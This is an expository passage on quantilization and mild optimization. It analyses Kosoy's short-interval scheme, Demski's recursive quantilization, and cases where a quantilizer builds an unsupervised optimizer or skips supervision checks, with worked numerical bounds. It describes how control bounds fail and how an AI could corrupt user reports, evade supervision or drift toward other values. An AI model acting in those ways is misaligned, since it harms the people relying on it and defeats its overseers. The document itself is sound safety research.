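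The gain comes from where the policy uses its allowance. It takes the first loan ten times as often as the human would from the same position, which a stepwise rule at q = 0.2 forbids. It would exceed the limit under whole-plan quantilization by even more, because ten such loans multiply the probability of a sequence by 10¹⁰. Neither violation matters if harm depends only on how much time the trader spends at each level of debt.

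However, the choice of policy depends heavily on the operators' estimate of η. Copying the human gives the best guarantee if η is above 0.98, while borrowing every day, like the maximizer, gives the best guarantee if η is below 0.12. Operators who believed η was 0.1 when it was 0.5 would therefore deploy the policy in the bottom row.

Experiments with trained agents also favor limits on visits, although with a different measure. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on proxy rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and in fine-tuning a language model on human preferences. They penalized departures from a base policy in either the probabilities of actions or the frequencies of visited states and actions. The penalty on visits led to better true reward in all four settings. In some of them, they had difficulty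 tuning the action penalty to both prevent exploitation of the proxy and allow a real improvement over the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the χ² divergence, which is the average squared distance of the visit ratio from 1, weighted by the base policy's visits. Their theorem assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, an assumption Kosoy's bound doesn't need. The divergence can also stay small when the ratio is large at a rare state. If the base policy visits a state once in a million steps, an agent can visit it a thousand times as often and add only about 1 to the divergence. The experiments therefore support comparing state visits instead of actions, but they don't test a cap on the largest ratio.

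### Where the method stops

The limit does not apply to penalties that depend on history. The debt example has a second solution with exactly the same visit frequencies, and so the same guaranteed value. Like the first, it borrows whenever it has no debt, but from moderate debt it borrows again only 1.1% of the time, and once in heavy debt it never repays. It therefore has a few endless spells of heavy debt instead of many short ones. If lenders panic only when heavy debt lasts ten days or more, the second policy spends a billion times as much time in that condition as the first.

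Operators who know about the ten-day threshold can fix this by including the number of days of heavy debt in the state, which raises the number of states from three to twelve. This fix doesn't work for the file of a million trades, where each purchase or sale writes one bit of a program, because the state would have to record the whole file so far, and there are 2 to the power of one million possible files. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would take too long. If the state records only the latest trade, an agent that flips one coin to choose between writing the dangerous code and writing the same code with every bit flipped has a visit ratio of 1.

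Because the penalty applies to states, the agent can take an action that the human never takes without being penalized, as long as the action leads only to familiar states. If a dishonest trade is harmful in itself, the state has to record which trade the agent just made for the penalty to cover it.

The linear program also takes the transition probabilities as given. If they are wrong, its calculated visit frequencies are wrong too, and the real ratio may exceed the intended one. Kosoy listed unknown processes as future work, along with continuous states and situations the agent can only partly observe.

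If the reference policy never visits a state, the adversary can put any penalty on that state without adding to the reference policy's cost. The linear program therefore forbids any action that could lead there, even with a probability of one in a billion. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has a similar game, in which the adversary picks the whole true reward function from all those with a given correlation to the proxy. Its constraints also become vacuous in states that the reference policy never visits. Under either rule, an agent can visit familiar states in better proportions, but it must avoid unfamiliar ones.

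### Short intervals and the user's own evaluation

In March 2021, Kosoy proposed a different way to act over a long period, which needs no list of states. It starts from the Hippocratic principle, the requirement that an AI shouldn't make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user handled them alone.

In the proposed scheme, the AI and the user share one output channel, such as a keyboard, and at each moment the AI either acts or lets the user act. The user is working on a long task and regularly forecasts how likely she is to succeed or fail, and how soon, if she carries on alone. The AI learns to predict her behavior and her forecasts. It quantilizes over a short interval, say an hour. The base distribution γ is what the user would do in that hour, and the proxy utility is the chance of success that she will report at the end of it.

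Some actions would raise the reported chance of success by misleading the user or tampering with the report. The scheme counts this corruption as failure. If the user's own behavior leads to corruption with probability ε, quantilization leads to it with probability at most ε/q. The AI can use this bound without recognizing corruption, because the user's forecast probability of failing soon is an upper limit on ε.

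*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, a mostly non-mathematical essay on the scheme, gives a numerical example. The user thinks she has a 99% chance of getting through the next hour without failing. If she is well calibrated, her own behavior leads to an irreversible failure at most 1% of the time. The AI draws five samples from its model of her next hour and takes the one it expects her to rate highest. This makes any course of action at most five times as likely as before, so the risk of failure is at most 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the AI probably does something much better than the user would have done.

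Whether the trade is worth making depends on the size of the improvement. Suppose that an hour of safe work leaves the user's true chance of eventual success at 40%, 50% or 60%, each equally likely. If the hour also carries a 1% risk of irreversible failure, her overall chance is 49.5% when she does the work herself. If the AI instead picks the best of five samples, her average chance is 58.6% when none of the five is a disaster. Even if a disaster always looks like the best option, the AI draws none 95.1% of the time, so her overall chance is 55.8%. The advantage disappears when the hourly risk reaches about 3.9%, and above that the AI should leave the work to the user.

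The interval has to be short because the tasks are hard. If the user would truly succeed in one of a thousand complete attempts, and corruption would produce a false report of success in one of a hundred, then ten of every eleven reported successes are false. A quantilizer that ranked complete attempts by their final reports would mostly pick false successes. Over an hour, the user is unlikely to fail at all, so an improved forecast is probably genuine. The AI can then start another interval from the improved position.

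As long as the forecasts remain sound, the risks from repeated steps add up rather than multiply. If the risk of failure is 0.01% in each new hour, best-of-five sampling makes it at most 0.05%, so the risk over a hundred hours is at most 5%, compared with 1% for the user alone. The improvements accumulate too. An accurate forecast of success already averages over everything the user might do next, so it doesn't change on average while she works alone. If an interval raises the forecast, the true chance of success has risen, even if the AI does nothing afterwards. But if an interval leaves the user in a more dangerous position and she doesn't notice, the forecasts are no longer sound, and the next interval's bound starts from the wrong ε.

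The AI can take only courses of action that the user would have some reasonable probability of taking. Kosoy accepts this restriction for the sake of safety, and presents quantilization only as proof that some method can satisfy the principle. A better method might use further assumptions, such as that the user is roughly rational.

### The dispute about long-term goals

In an online discussion of the proposal, a commenter doubted that an AI could do much better than people by passing only through situations that people recognize as good, since chess programs beat humans partly with moves that look bad to many humans. The commenter then realized that the example could also favor Kosoy. A program restricted to moves that some group of players considers good could probably still beat every player in the group. The players might be wrong about why the moves were good, and they would be pleasantly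 surprised again and again during the game.

Kosoy described an AI that uses the scheme to play a game. In each cycle, it finds a short line of moves to a position that the user rates as good but would need luck to reach alone. By repeating this through the game, it plays much better than the user but worse than a program that simply tries to win. It might lose to an unconstrained rival, but Kosoy thought it might be strong enough.

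The commenter's second example was an AI that considers it overwhelmingly important to turn off the stars until the universe is colder. If people find this frightening and forbid frightening plans, the AI will look for a version that doesn't frighten them. The commenter argued that quantilization would not stop it, because so many of the actions that both the AI and the humans rate highest would serve that goal. Kosoy replied that, by the cost bound, the quantilizer is unlikely to turn off the stars if the probability that the user alone would decide to do so is far below q, and that the scheme sets q accordingly.

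That reply is right for a single decision, but the commenter answered that turning off the stars is a set of outcomes that many small actions can bring closer. If the AI ranks each small action by how well it serves the distant goal, every choice is biased toward that goal, and the bound for repeated quantilization is much weaker than the bound for a whole plan. In the debt example, too, each loan is ordinary, but together the loans lead to a state that the human almost never reaches.

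Kosoy answered that in each interval the AI seeks only a high evaluation from the user at the end of that interval, and then starts again. It never ranks actions by a distant goal, so it doesn't work toward one in steps small enough to look normal. The commenter conceded the point, having read "short-term quantilization" as choosing among short plans ranked by their long-run value. The objection holds against that version, but in Kosoy's scheme the future affects the AI's choices only through the user's forecast.

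The commenter added that this "puts a lot of weight on these estimates", and the exchange did not resolve that worry. The bound of ε/q covers corrupted reports because corruption is rare when the user works alone, but honest misjudgment may be common. If a chess player overrates the attacking position in 30% of the lines she would naturally choose, the bound for best-of-five sampling is 150%, which is vacuous. Because the AI selects for high ratings, it will also favor the positions she overrates, and the next interval starts from one of them.

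Kosoy suggested earlier in the discussion that a user can judge well without understanding every detail. For example, a player who knows that a program found a move by searching the entire game tree knows that the move is good, even if she can't see why. That helps when she can verify how the program found the move. The scheme also needs the AI to predict the user's behavior and ratings accurately enough, and *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* questions whether anyone could prove this for a highly capable learning system without first showing that the system has no aims of its own.

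## When each round's output becomes the next base distribution

In Kosoy's scheme, the user supplies the base distribution for every interval through her behavior, and the proxy utility through her forecasts. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, proposed recursive quantilization, in which people supply both only once. After that, the systems selected in one round of quantilization supply the base distribution and the proxy utility for the next. His first sketch of the idea is dated July 2018 on LessWrong. *Learning Normativity*, from November 2020, gives a formal model, and *Recursive Quantilizers II*, from December 2020, revises the model and gives Demski's own objections to it.

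### Quantilizing the quantilizer's inputs

The scheme selects question-answering systems instead of actions. Such a system can answer an ordinary question, such as how to treat a disease, but it can also answer "What would be a safe distribution of systems to choose from?" and "How should we score a system?" The revised procedure has five steps:

1. People supply a base distribution γ₁ over systems and a proxy utility U₁ that scores them.
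2. A quantilizer samples systems from the top fraction q of γ₁, as ranked by U₁.
3. A statistical model learns to imitate the quantilizer's output, which makes further samples cheap.
4. Two systems come from this model as independent samples. One proposes a new proxy utility, U₂, and the other proposes a new base distribution, γ₂.
5. The quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of γ₂, as ranked by U₂, and the procedure returns to step 3. It ends when another round would leave the distribution of systems unchanged.

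Users then ask questions of a system sampled from the final distribution. The two samples in step 4 are independent, so no system scores itself.

The recursion is there because people can't write down a proxy utility they would trust a powerful optimizer with. They could have a program learn one from human feedback, but they might specify the learning method wrongly too. *Learning Normativity* gives the example of a person whose feedback is less reliable right before lunch. A good learner would discover this and discount that feedback. But its rule for discounting feedback may also be faulty, so it should be able to revise that rule, then the rule for revising it, and so on without end. Recursive quantilization handles all these levels with the same kind of system, because one that can score answers can also score ways of scoring.

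Demski also wanted people to keep control. U₁ is based on a literal reading of all human feedback, so people can always add feedback against a behavior and start again, and the first round will remove systems with that behavior. Later rounds can use a less literal reading of the same feedback.

The November version did not stop malicious systems in the first distribution from choosing innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs. Penalizing the malicious systems in the final distribution would achieve nothing, because they would no longer be in it. In the December version, people also label examples of suspicious code and reasoning, and U₁ uses these labels to evaluate systems from the first round on.

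### The bound after six rounds

Suppose a system drawn from γ₁ is catastrophic with probability c. By the cost bound, a system from the first round is catastrophic with probability at most c/q. If the first round's output becomes the base distribution for the second, the second round's bound is (c/q)/q, and after k rounds

Pr(catastrophic system) ≤ c/qᵏ

With c = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.1, the bound is 1 in 100,000 after one round, 1 in 100 after four and 1 in 10 after five. After six rounds it is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Demski's procedure runs until nothing changes, which could take far more than six rounds.

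If the proxy utility stays the same, the bound also can't be made any smaller. The top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth, so k rounds at q are the same as one round at qᵏ. Six rounds at q = 0.1 select the best-rated millionth of γ₁. If U₁ rates the catastrophic systems highest, every system selected is catastrophic.

Some training methods multiply selection in this way on purpose. *BOND* (2024) trains a language model to imitate best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best-scoring of N samples, and then repeats the process on the trained model. M rounds are equivalent to best-of-Nᴹ on the original model, so twenty rounds with N = 2 match picking the best of about a million samples. The cross-entropy method, an older search algorithm, repeatedly scores a sample of solutions and refocuses its distribution on the top few percent (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy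 Method Optimizes for Quantiles*). Repeated quantilization with a fixed score is therefore ordinary optimization in small steps, so any safety that recursion adds has to come from better proxy utilities and better base distributions.

Additive cost doesn't help either, because it keeps the total cost factor at 1/q only while the base distribution stays fixed. Here the base distribution gets worse, so the bound for the sixth round is vacuous even if the operators count that round's harm separately.

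Demski's scheme gives a weaker guarantee than c/qᵏ, because the second base distribution is proposed by one of the systems in the first round's output rather than being that output itself. The cost bound limits how often the first round selects a catastrophic system, but it does not limit how dangerous a distribution an acceptable system might propose by mistake. To get c/qᵏ, we have to assume that the proposals are on average no more dangerous than the distribution the proposers came from.

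### How fast each round would have to improve

Demski suggested that this problem might be avoidable because each round very probably yields better proxy utilities and base distributions, which should make later systems better at detecting catastrophes. Those systems could then select against dangers that earlier ones could only limit by optimizing less. If the risk falls fast enough from one round to the next, the total risk could stay negligible however many rounds there are.

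Using each round's output as the next base distribution keeps the total risk bounded if every new base distribution is independently known to have at most half the catastrophe probability of the one before. The bounds for successive rounds are then c/q, c/(2q), c/(4q) and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2c/q. With c = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.1, the total risk is at most 1 in 50,000, even over infinitely many rounds.

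Halving the base distribution's risk each round is demanding because each round of selection can raise the risk by a factor of 1/q. If the first round's output may be catastrophic with probability up to 10⁻⁵, the second base distribution's probability must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 20 times lower. In general, if each new base distribution has r times the catastrophe probability allowed for the previous output, the bound changes by a factor of r/q per round, and its sum over unlimited rounds is finite only if r is less than q. If better systems only halve the risk of the output they came from, the bound grows fivefold per round at q = 0.1. It then passes 1 in the ninth round, whereas with no reduction it would reach 1 in the sixth.

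Demski said it wasn't clear how to argue that the improvement would be large enough, and nothing in the scheme shows that it is. People vouch only for γ₁. From the second round on, the evidence that a base distribution is safe comes from systems that earlier rounds selected, and the operators need to establish that those systems are reliable.

Outside testing would be independent, but the number of tests required grows quickly. To be 95% confident that fewer than one system in a million is catastrophic, testers need to test about three million systems in a row without finding a catastrophic one. If that limit is halved ten times, they need about three billion. They also have to recognize a catastrophic system when they test it, and a system that gives good answers now may propose a dangerous base distribution three rounds later.

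Methods that do control total risk over many rounds keep the evaluator outside the process being improved. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same arithmetic as the halving argument, in which error budgets of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on keep the total error to at most δ, under a condition on each step. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a complete procedure around such budgets. A program proposes a change to itself, and a separate test compares the changed version with the current one on fresh data. The k-th test may wrongly accept a change with probability at most δ/[k(k+1)], and these limits also add up to δ. The guarantee of steady improvement requires a fixed measure of success and a test that the program cannot alter, but recursive quantilization is designed to replace its measure of success every round.

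### Drift toward other values

Demski's other main objection is to the randomness that makes a quantilizer safe. One unlucky sample can supply a poor proxy utility, which selects a poor system, which then supplies an input to a later round. He saw no basic effect that would correct this, because a round's output will be poor if either of its inputs is poor enough.

Errors of this kind spread quickly. Suppose 1% of first-round systems are poor enough to spoil whatever they help to select. If nothing corrects the errors, 1.99% of second-round systems are poor, because each needs two good inputs. The share reaches 47% in the seventh round and 72% in the eighth, even if no new errors occur.

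Correction can reverse this if selection still yields a good system more than half the time when one input is poor, because a small share of poor systems then shrinks from round to round. Demski calls the region where this happens a basin of attraction. A system stays inside it only if the proposed base distributions always contain enough good systems and the proxy utilities are sound enough to catch particular errors. γ₁ therefore has to put the process inside the basin with very high probability. Independent scoring helps with errors that affect one system at a time, but all the systems derive from the same γ₁ and U₁, so they may share a mistake and fail to detect it in each other.

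A simpler training loop shows how a shared mistake can grow. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a method in which a language model generates responses and scores each one by the log-probability it assigns to that response. Training then shifts the model toward higher-scoring responses. This helps on questions where the model already favors the right answer. But if the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the wrong answer scores higher and becomes more likely with each round.

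Demski expected many equally coherent sets of values, each with its own basin of attraction, so values that drift may not return to the same place. Jérémy, who reviewed *Learning Normativity* in 2021, similarly pointed out that self-examining processes need not all reach the same conclusions about norms. Arriving at most of these other sets of values would be a catastrophe from the human point of view.

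Demski concluded that c may be larger than the q needed to find a good system. Suppose one system in a million under γ₁ fits the human feedback closely and has the intended values. The quantilizer then needs a q of about one in a million to find such a system reliably. If systems with other coherent values are a hundred times as common, c is at least one in 10,000 and c/q is at least 100, so the bound is vacuous in the first round.

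The selected system might still be good. Systems with other values fit the feedback badly, so an accurate U₁ would rank them low. But the operators would then depend entirely on U₁ being accurate, and they chose quantilization because they didn't trust U₁ that far.

*value learning in the absence of ground truth*, a 2024 comparison of ways to handle uncertain values, is more optimistic. It rates recursive quantilization the most promising approach it covers, partly because each layer of systems vets the next and should improve on it. Demski objects that a layer can also vet badly, and the layers after it then inherit the error.

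### Staying close, improving and stopping

Demski thought neither objection was necessarily fatal, but he suspected quantilizers were the wrong starting point. In the comments on his post, he proposed several repairs.

One option is to sample only systems close to the current one. The quantilizer then only has to improve the system it has, rather than find a good one among all possible systems. The assumption about catastrophes is also weaker, since they only have to be rare among small modifications of a good system. This option directly addresses the case where c exceeds q, but it requires people to begin with a good system in the right format, such as a large neural network.

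It also requires a measure of how close two systems are. A small change to a network's weights might reverse its proxy utility, so Demski suggested comparing the systems' answers instead of their weights. However, a system could give nearly identical answers and differ only in preferring successors with a reversed proxy utility. The measure would then have to compare the answers of the successors and of their successors too. Comparing more generations catches more dangerous changes but makes nearby systems harder to sample.

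Even with a good measure, many small steps can add up to a large change. A commenter compared the problem to evolution, in which an organism can't change itself arbitrarily within one generation, but a lineage can change almost without limit over many generations.

Demski therefore also wanted every round to improve on the last, and the process to stop when it couldn't safely rule out the current system and all earlier ones. Sampling from the top half isn't enough for this, because a good system may already outrank nearly all its neighbors. Each round has to be more selective as the system improves. If only one neighbor in 1,000 is better, q can be at most 0.001, and the cost factor is at least 1,000.

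This does give the operators a definite stopping point. If one neighbor in a million is catastrophic and they accept a 1% risk per round, q can't go below 1 in 10,000, so they have to stop once fewer than one neighbor in 10,000 is an improvement. Demski suggested requiring improvement on several measures at once, including the safety of a system's reasoning and the quality of the base distributions it proposes. This would make the process stop sooner.

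The weak point is verifying that a change is an improvement. Wu and colleagues ran a program that adjusted a numerical solver and adopted changes after screening them on only eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, the program adopted at least one change that was not a real improvement, even though the measure of success was fixed and known exactly.

Demski would also require the risk of catastrophe to fall sharply, perhaps by half, in each round. This condition keeps the total risk below 2c/q. However, earlier systems would estimate the risk, and Demski acknowledged that "one bad risk evaluation in the chain can itself become a catastrophe." The requirement doesn't include a trustworthy way to check that each round meets it.

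*SAHOO* (2026) has a working stopping rule that relies on outside checks. Its self-improvement loop halts, for example, when quality changes by less than 0.01 in three consecutive rounds or when a measure of goal drift passes a threshold. People label examples of drift from early rounds, and the system uses these labels to weight the measure's components. Such a check doesn't depend on the latest model's judgment, but it may miss kinds of drift that weren't in the early examples.

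A strict check also rejects safe changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies gates that classify each proposed change as safe or unsafe when the two kinds overlap on the features the gate can measure. To keep the total risk finite, the gate has to become stricter over time. If its risk halves with each step, it accepts only a finite expected number of safe changes, even over an endless run. If safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, a gate that accepts one unsafe change in 100,000 accepts about one safe change in 1,800, and a gate a thousand times as strict accepts about one in 500,000. Scrivens shows that a gate can avoid this limit by accepting only changes with a proof of safety, but for recursive quantilization someone would have to prove that a system will propose safe base distributions.

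Demski's ideal for training with new feedback avoids long chains of trust in another way. Whenever people have gathered enough feedback, they restart from γ₁ and U₁ with all of it included. The new run uses none of the earlier systems, and its bound starts again from c. Demski considered constant restarts impractical and offered them as an ideal to approximate. Within each run, the operators still have to stop before the bound becomes too weak to be useful. At c = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.1, a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 for the final system allows three rounds.

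## When a sampled action builds an optimizer

Recursive quantilization creates new systems by design. An ordinary quantilizer can also create one, because the actions in its base distribution γ may include writing a program, training an AI or founding a company. If the new system pursues a goal by its own search, it is a built optimizer. The quantilizer's limit on optimization does not carry over to it unless the quantilizer builds one in.

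### The objection to satisficers

Stuart Armstrong raised this worry before quantilizers were proposed, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He considered a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is an expected utility of 9. It can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips. But if it can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach the threshold, and is easier than the direct plan when that plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so the maximizer can expect at least as many paperclips, unless others penalize it for being a maximizer.

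Several commenters asked why a satisficer that already meets its threshold would bother to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Armstrong answered that staying the same and rewriting itself may both be good enough, and the rule then doesn't choose between them. Another comment gave a contrived case where only the rewrite is good enough. A game show contestant needs an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is too few. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 to get 10, so she expects exactly 9.

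An agent that can't modify its own code can still build a maximizer. One commenter thought this was the more realistic problem, because a maximizing "minion" built to gather resources for a satisficer could keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has met its goal. Another pointed out that a self-replicating paperclip machine would be extremely dangerous even if it were far from being a maximizer.

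*Mild optimization*, an encyclopedia entry on agents that don't try too hard, calls a satisficer reflectively consistent because it can approve of building another satisficer, but not reflectively stable because it can also approve of building a maximizer. The entry adds that opportunities to optimize are everywhere. Even a thermostat is a small optimizer that forces part of the world to one temperature, and at many steps of a computation, taking the best option is as easy as taking a random good one.

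### The reply, and the case that the bound covers what an agent builds

MIRI responded to the objection in 2015 by arguing that building a maximizer isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, though it may be a good way to satisfice. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to delegate to a maximizer as an agent that samples from the base distribution γ, however high the result scores under U. If delegation is very unlikely under γ, the quantilizer will rarely delegate.

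The reply depends entirely on γ, because quantilization does not itself favor building restrained systems. If people are equally likely to build a maximizer and to build another quantilizer, U ranks the maximizer higher, and a small enough q leaves only the maximizer. Likewise, between two quantilizers, U will usually favor the one with the smaller top fraction.

The cost bound gives the reply a more exact form. Let c(a) count every harm that follows from action a, including whatever a built optimizer does years later. The proof never asks how an action causes harm, so the bound applies unchanged. It also holds for each outcome separately. Write Pr(o | a) for the probability that action a leads to outcome o. Then the quantilizer's probability of outcome o is

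Σ Q(a)·Pr(o | a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a)·Pr(o | a)

and the right-hand side is 1/q times the base distribution's probability of the same outcome. If copying a human would rarely end with a rogue program in control of the firm's money, quantilizing will end that way at most 1/q times as often.

Harmful creations must therefore be rare whenever the base distribution's expected cost is low. Suppose the operators know that a human trader's expected hidden cost is at most 500 dollars per decision, and that a certain kind of program would do 10 billion dollars of damage. Human traders then create such a program in at most one decision in 20 million, because creating it more often would by itself push the expected cost above 500 dollars. A 0.01-quantilizer creates one in at most one decision in 200,000. The argument doesn't depend on whether the program counts as an optimizer, so it also covers the self-replicating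 paperclip machine.

A participant in an online discussion of mild optimizers used this reasoning to argue that a quantilizer is reflectively stable, meaning that it almost never follows a plan that gets around its own restraint. If a sampled plan builds an optimizer that leads to a bad result, either that plan has a very low base probability or the assumed limit on the base distribution's cost was false. The argument also works for a long course of action if the agent quantilizes whole plans. The participant concluded that this makes the cost limit the hard part.

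### One chance in ten thousand

If an action sampled from the base distribution builds an optimizer with probability b, the quantilizer builds one with probability at most b/q. The probability reaches that limit when actions that build an optimizer score higher on U than all others, which is likely when the optimizer is good at raising U.

Add an eleventh option to the trader's list. On one day in 10,000, the human trader writes a program that looks for profitable trades by itself and makes them with the firm's money. U rates this at 10 million dollars, a hundred times as much as trade A. (The extra probability comes out of trade J.)

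| q | Chance of writing the program | Expected profit ($ thousands) | Share of profit from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 38 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 199 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,090 | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10,000 | 100% |

The optimizer program has little effect at q = 0.2, but at q = 0.0001 the quantilizer writes it every time, so the random choice that was supposed to make the agent safe has only one option left. If an operator lowers q and profit rises, the increase comes mostly from the optimizer taking over.

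The risk also accumulates over repeated decisions, because writing the program once is enough to cause the harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that decides afresh every day has a 92% chance of writing it within 250 trading days, compared with about 2.5% for the human trader. Costs are additive here, so the cost factor stays at 100, but 100 times a human risk of 2.5% is more than 100%, which makes the bound vacuous.

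Hard tasks make the problem worse in a way that no choice of q can fix. For example, if one human attempt in 100,000 solves a research problem directly and one in 10,000 solves it by building an optimizer, then ten of every eleven successes come from built optimizers. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.00011 raises the quantilizer's success rate from 1.1% to 100% but leaves that proportion unchanged.

The operators could try to delete such actions from γ. They would then need q = 0.00001 to succeed reliably by direct work, and at that setting the guarantee allows the expected value of any other hidden cost to be up to 100,000 times its value under γ. They would also have to decide which actions count as building an optimizer, which is hard, as the thermostat example shows.

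### The supervision that the base distribution assumes

The outcome bound assumes that Pr(o | a) is the same whether the human or the quantilizer takes action a. That assumption is doubtful when the action is a project that someone has to work on until it is finished.

A human who writes a trading program will normally watch it, test it on small sums and switch it off when it behaves oddly. If the human writes such a program on one day in 10,000, and one program in a hundred escapes this supervision and ruins the firm, then the human ruins the firm this way on one day in a million. Operators who apply the cost bound at q = 0.01 will expect the quantilizer to do so on at most one day in 10,000. But the quantilizer writes the program on one day in a hundred. If it never supervises the program, and an unsupervised program always ruins the firm, the risk is one day in a hundred, which is 100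 times the limit the operators expect.

Stepwise quantilization favors leaving the program unsupervised. Checking it takes time and produces nothing that day, so U ranks checking low. If the human checks on nine days in ten, actions that skip the check make up the top tenth of the base distribution, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 skips it every day. The human would skip ten checks in a row in about one of every 10 billion ten-day periods.

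Whole-plan quantilization fixes this if each plan is a policy that includes reactions to what the program does and lasts as long as the program runs. "Write the program and neglect it" is then a single plan with a base probability of one in a million, so the quantilizer follows it with probability at most one in 10,000, even if neglect scores higher than supervision under U. If the plan covers only a month and the program runs for years, the human's cost estimate still depends on someone watching the program after the plan ends.

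Once the program is running, its decisions are not sampled from the base distribution γ, so it can make with certainty a trade that people make once in a billion decisions. This doesn't contradict the outcome bound, because sampling from γ would also occasionally produce the program, and the same trade would follow. The cap limits how often the quantilizer creates the program, but not what the program does afterwards.

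The only protection is therefore that such a program is rarely created, and for a large enough harm it must be extremely rare. If the program would do 10 billion dollars of damage and the operators accept an expected loss of 1,000 dollars per decision, b can't be more than one in a billion at q = 0.01. The program might also build further programs, each better at raising U than the last, and c(a) has to include the damage from all of them.

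### Counting the quantilizer's choices in bits

According to a 2021 critique, a quantilizer is for practical purposes equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. At q = 0.01, that is 6.6 bits, enough to choose one option out of a hundred.

A quantilizer and an optimizer that can output n bits can each match the other, if allowed a constant number of extra bits. Suppose the base distribution γ gives any strategy that needs n bits to describe a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. The best strategy of at most n bits then has roughly that probability, so a quantilizer with q slightly below 2⁻ⁿ does at least as well as the optimizer. In the other direction, a random-number generator can be used to make a long numbered list of samples from γ. About one sample in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ of γ, so the optimizer can name a sample of that quality with little more than n bits.

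With n = 6.6, a list of 100 samples has a 63% chance of including at least one from the top 1%. Raising the chance to 99% takes 459 samples and 8.8 bits, only 2.2 bits more.

The critic seems to have been too quick to consider quantilizers a failure on this ground, because how much an agent can do with a few bits depends on the base distribution. The critic's reason was that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was not satisfied with that approach. A reply to the critique compared two ways of making coffee with a humanoid robot. If γ consists of random signals to the motors, nearly every sample makes the robot twitch on the floor, and q has to be astronomically small before anything useful happens. If γ imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 does better than they do.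 That quantilizer is equivalent to an imitation of a human plus an optimizer that contributes two bits.

A quantilizer can build an optimizer even though its bits amount to less than one character of computer text, which is not enough to design a new AI. The bits only have to make up the difference between what γ would do anyway and what the agent does. Making an action with base probability b certain requires log₂(1/b) bits. For the trading program with b = 0.0001, that is 13.3 bits, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has half of them. Being 6.6 bits short leaves it with a 1% chance of writing the program, which is b/q again.

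If the trader can download the program, its length doesn't affect this calculation. The code might be a billion bits long, but only the bits needed to specify the decision to download and run it count. Suppose the program also needs a 20-bit setting to work, and people who run it choose the setting at random. The action then requires about 33 bits, and the quantilizer's chance of taking it falls to one in 100 million. If the program comes with the right setting, the chance returns to 1%. If people in the trader's position run such a program on one day in a hundred, 6.6 bits are enough for the quantilizer to run it every time. An output limit therefore protects against a new optimizer design only to the extent that the base distribution doesn't already supply a working optimizer.

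For a stepwise quantilizer, the bits add up over decisions, and 200 decisions at q = 0.01 supply enough to specify a program of about 160 characters. These figures exclude the search the program does when it runs. A program that picks the best of a billion plans adds about 30 bits of selection. *Mild optimization* proposes that an agent should count the optimizing power of whatever it creates against its own limit, but log₂(1/q) measures only the quantilizer's own selection.

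### Simple plans and human plans

How often an action sampled from γ builds an optimizer depends on what kind of distribution γ is. Theorists often use a simplicity prior, which halves a plan's probability for each extra bit in its description. The participant who defended the quantilizer's stability saw this as the main difficulty, because such priors don't clearly separate plans that create optimizers from plans that don't, so plans that create one will make up most of the probability in some region at the top of the ranking.

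A direct plan for a hard task might take 1,000 bits to describe, because it has to contain the solution. A plan to write a search program, give it the goal and let it find the solution might take 900. The prior would then make the second plan 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely as the first. In the earlier research problem, the ratio was only ten to one.

Another participant had been thinking of γ as the behavior of a person at a particular interface. The agent would then never modify itself into a maximizer, because people are presumably not quantilizers and so don't take actions that turn a quantilizer into a maximizer. It could still create a successor, because people do write programs that act on their own. *Mild optimization* similarly argues that a sufficiently advanced human intelligence would at some stage get lazy and build an AI to do the work, since that takes only bounded effort.

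The first participant had two doubts about relying on human behavior. An agent confined to behavior that someone has already judged acceptable may not be capable enough to be useful. And learning how safe the base distribution is might require running it many times, including its most dangerous actions. In practice, the operators would also have to use a trained model of human behavior, which may assign some probability to actions no human would take.

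I think a human γ is still the better starting point, because someone could then investigate b by studying people. But b will probably rise. As tools for building software agents improve, people will create agents more often, and a quantilizer that copies current human behavior will do so too, even at the same q.

### A worst case over many utility functions

An agent that judges itself by U alone has a reason to remove its own randomness. The expected utility of a random mixture of actions is a weighted average of the actions' expected utilities, so it cannot exceed that of the best action. Infrafunctions are a proposed replacement for utility functions that removes this reason.

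An infrafunction is a worst case over a set S of utility functions. It scores a probability distribution P over actions by the lowest expected utility that any member of S assigns to it:

F(P) = min Σ P(a)·V(a), where V ranges over S

If a set has no lowest value, its greatest lower bound is used instead. An ordinary utility function is the case where a single function determines the minimum. With more functions, F is concave, which means that a mixture of two distributions scores at least the average of their scores, weighted as in the mixture. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, every concave way of scoring distributions is a worst case over some set of utility functions.

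To recover quantilization, let S contain every V whose average distance from U under the base distribution is at most ε:

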